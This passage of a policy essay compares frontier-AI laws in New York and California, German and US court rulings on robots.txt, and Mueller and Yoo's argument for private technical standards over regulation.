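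New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law uses the word "approaches". New York's wording gives the state slightly stronger grounds for argument, but still sets no minimum for what a framework must contain.

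New York has a stronger regulator. Its new office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. They must also file a statement with the office every two years that identifies the company and its main owners, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

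In both states, the office may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's own requirement. If a developer then chooses to follow that document, failing to meet its standards counts as breaking the state law. A volunteer group's text can't qualify because the document must be federal, but the provision shows that a law can make a non-binding text enforceable with little drafting.

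### Courts and the meaning of a signal

A German court and an American court gave very different weight to robots.txt and similar measures when deciding what a website's refusal means.

In the German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes huge lists of image links and captions for training AI. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 to check that its caption matched. The picture agency's website forbade automated downloading in its terms of use, which were written in ordinary language. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under an exception for scientific research. It also remarked that ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can now read it.

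The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result on 10 December 2025, but took a stricter view of the refusal. It required that machines could process the sentence when LAION copied the picture, and Kneschke had not shown that they could in 2021. A refusal in a format that crawlers already read, such as robots.txt, would have met that objection far more easily. European copyright law thus gives a volunteer format an effect that its authors never claimed for it, since the right line in a file may turn otherwise lawful copying into infringement.

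The American case went the other way. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, arguing in part that crawling its sites against robots.txt broke the US ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*. He reasoned that a robots.txt file, like a keep-off-the-grass sign, is only a request and does not stop crawlers, so it doesn't control access in the way the statute requires.

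The file can still matter, because it tells people what the owner wants. US law allows damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A publisher could argue that a company acted wilfully if it read the file and copied the page anyway. For 1,000 articles, that would raise the maximum from $30 million to $150 million. The argument works only if the copying was unlawful, and AI companies say that training is fair use.

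Courts may also use technical standards to judge whether a company was careful. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that a company sued over an injury could offer its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably, though the evidence wouldn't settle the case. By the same logic, an injured person could point to a well-known precaution the company had skipped. If an agent leaked someone's email, for example, that person could cite OWASP's advice to give the agent read-only access.

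### What the rules have changed

The clearest effects so far are on what companies publish. California has turned developers' safety frameworks from promises into legal duties, so a watchdog can now compare a release with the framework and name the law the company may have broken. From January 2027, California's emergency office must also publish yearly figures on critical incidents. The figures may be very small because few events meet the definition.

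Evidence that binding rules have changed how models or crawlers behave is harder to find. In Liu and colleagues' test, months before the Code appeared, the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already obeying robots.txt, and Meta later refused to sign the Code. The Code therefore can't explain why the companies began obeying, though it may discourage them from stopping. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this. After signing, it withdrew its promise to obey robots.txt for ChatGPT-User, which the Code didn't cover, but kept it for GPTBot, which the Code did cover. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI also kept the promise for its search crawler, which the Code doesn't clearly cover.

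The penalties differ enough to affect how much change to expect. If a safety rule cost Northmoor $25 million a year more than the company gained from it, California would have to prove 25 separate violations in a year, each with the maximum penalty, to match that cost. New York would have to prove nine. A single EU fine could reach that sum at a small fraction of the maximum. But a public lawsuit by a state may also lose the company customers or bring its internal records into court, and those losses could easily exceed $1 million.

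State laws also face federal opposition. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

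### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo would rely more on private standards than on laws like these. They call private standards the most promising "second-best" choice and argue that they should be compared with regulation as it exists, since any real arrangement looks bad beside a perfect one.

Their first argument is that everyone is stuck with a poor technical design if a government mandates it, whereas companies can abandon a poor voluntary standard. They cite the Clipper Chip, an American encryption system of the 1990s that gave police a way to read messages. The government gave up on it after a researcher found serious flaws and few people adopted it. Wi-Fi, by contrast, beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to a home network because it had better range and speed.

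They also argue that industry knows more and reacts faster than government. New AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 in the private sector, which few agencies can match. EU officials had spent more than a year on a draft AI Act built around single-purpose systems when the release of ChatGPT forced them to rewrite it. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation may become outdated, they warn, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. Finally, a private standard can apply in every country at once, while governments have struggled for years to agree on rules for data and trade.

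The Hugging Face incident supports the argument about foresight. California's legislators guessed which incidents would matter, and the first notable one fell outside their definitions. But no private standard required OpenAI to report the hack either. The recent record on speed favours neither side. The IETF's working group on AI training still had no finished text after almost two years, while the EU's Code, led by officials, took less than one. California has also addressed part of the concern about training thresholds. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total and requires its technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

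Mueller and Yoo are most careful about whether companies would comply. They accept that a standard that makes products work together spreads by itself, but one that only costs companies money may not. For the second kind, they rely on outside pressure from existing liability law, damage to a company's reputation and, above all, the threat that government will step in if voluntary efforts fail.

That threat has to be believable, and often it hasn't been. In February 2012 the White House welcomed the advertising industry's promise to honour the Do Not Track signal, and the Federal Trade Commission had been urging companies to adopt such a signal. But Congress passed no law, and the advertisers left the talks the next year. Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The order against state AI laws weakens the threat further.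 Compliance with Global Privacy Control, by contrast, rose after California's first penalty, though perhaps not only because of it.

The shared training token is a partial test of the argument from reputation. Mueller and Yoo predict "immense public backlash" if companies leave an inclusive standards group to write weaker rules elsewhere. When four developers bypassed the IETF's working group in October 2026, publishers complained, but five weeks later none of the four had changed course. The case doesn't quite match the one Mueller and Yoo describe, because the developers used the group's definition, and five weeks is a short time.

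Both systems are vulnerable to capture, where an industry gains control of the body that is supposed to restrain it. Mueller and Yoo observe that big companies lobby regulators too, and that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers have different interests, which stops any of them from dominating. In the IETF's group, conflicting interests prevented domination but also agreement, and the developers then settled the matter themselves. Sponsors' money and paid staff time bias other bodies towards industry.

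They propose a sensible remedy, requiring consensus within each class of participant. Civil-society groups that made up 15 percent of a body could then block a decision by objecting almost unanimously, which would not be enough under ordinary consensus rules. None of the four open bodies that produce most informal AI texts requires consensus by class. The two authors are equally critical of ISO, the most formal venue, because it admits people only through national bodies and so gives independent experts no direct way in.

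A larger difference between governments and standards bodies is that governments can compel companies to disclose information. Bonta can subpoena OpenAI, and the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, while the IETF, OWASP and MLCommons can only ask. When harms take place inside a laboratory, outsiders who can only ask will learn no more than the company is willing to show. This is a strong reason not to leave severe risks to private standards alone.

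Mueller and Yoo would probably agree with part of that, since they want government to enforce the commitments companies make. SB 53 comes fairly close to their design, because companies write the rules and the state steps in when they break them. The design therefore shares SB 53's weaknesses. If the state enforces only what a company has promised, the company has a reason to promise little.

New York legislators are considering two ways to fix this. *S10456* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require the new state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. Another of his pending Senate bills concerns outside verifiers, who would be hired by the developer, as under the White House Accord, to check that it follows its own framework. If the first bill passes, officials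 will need to decide what a minimum framework contains, and an open group that had already written a precise text could offer it to them.
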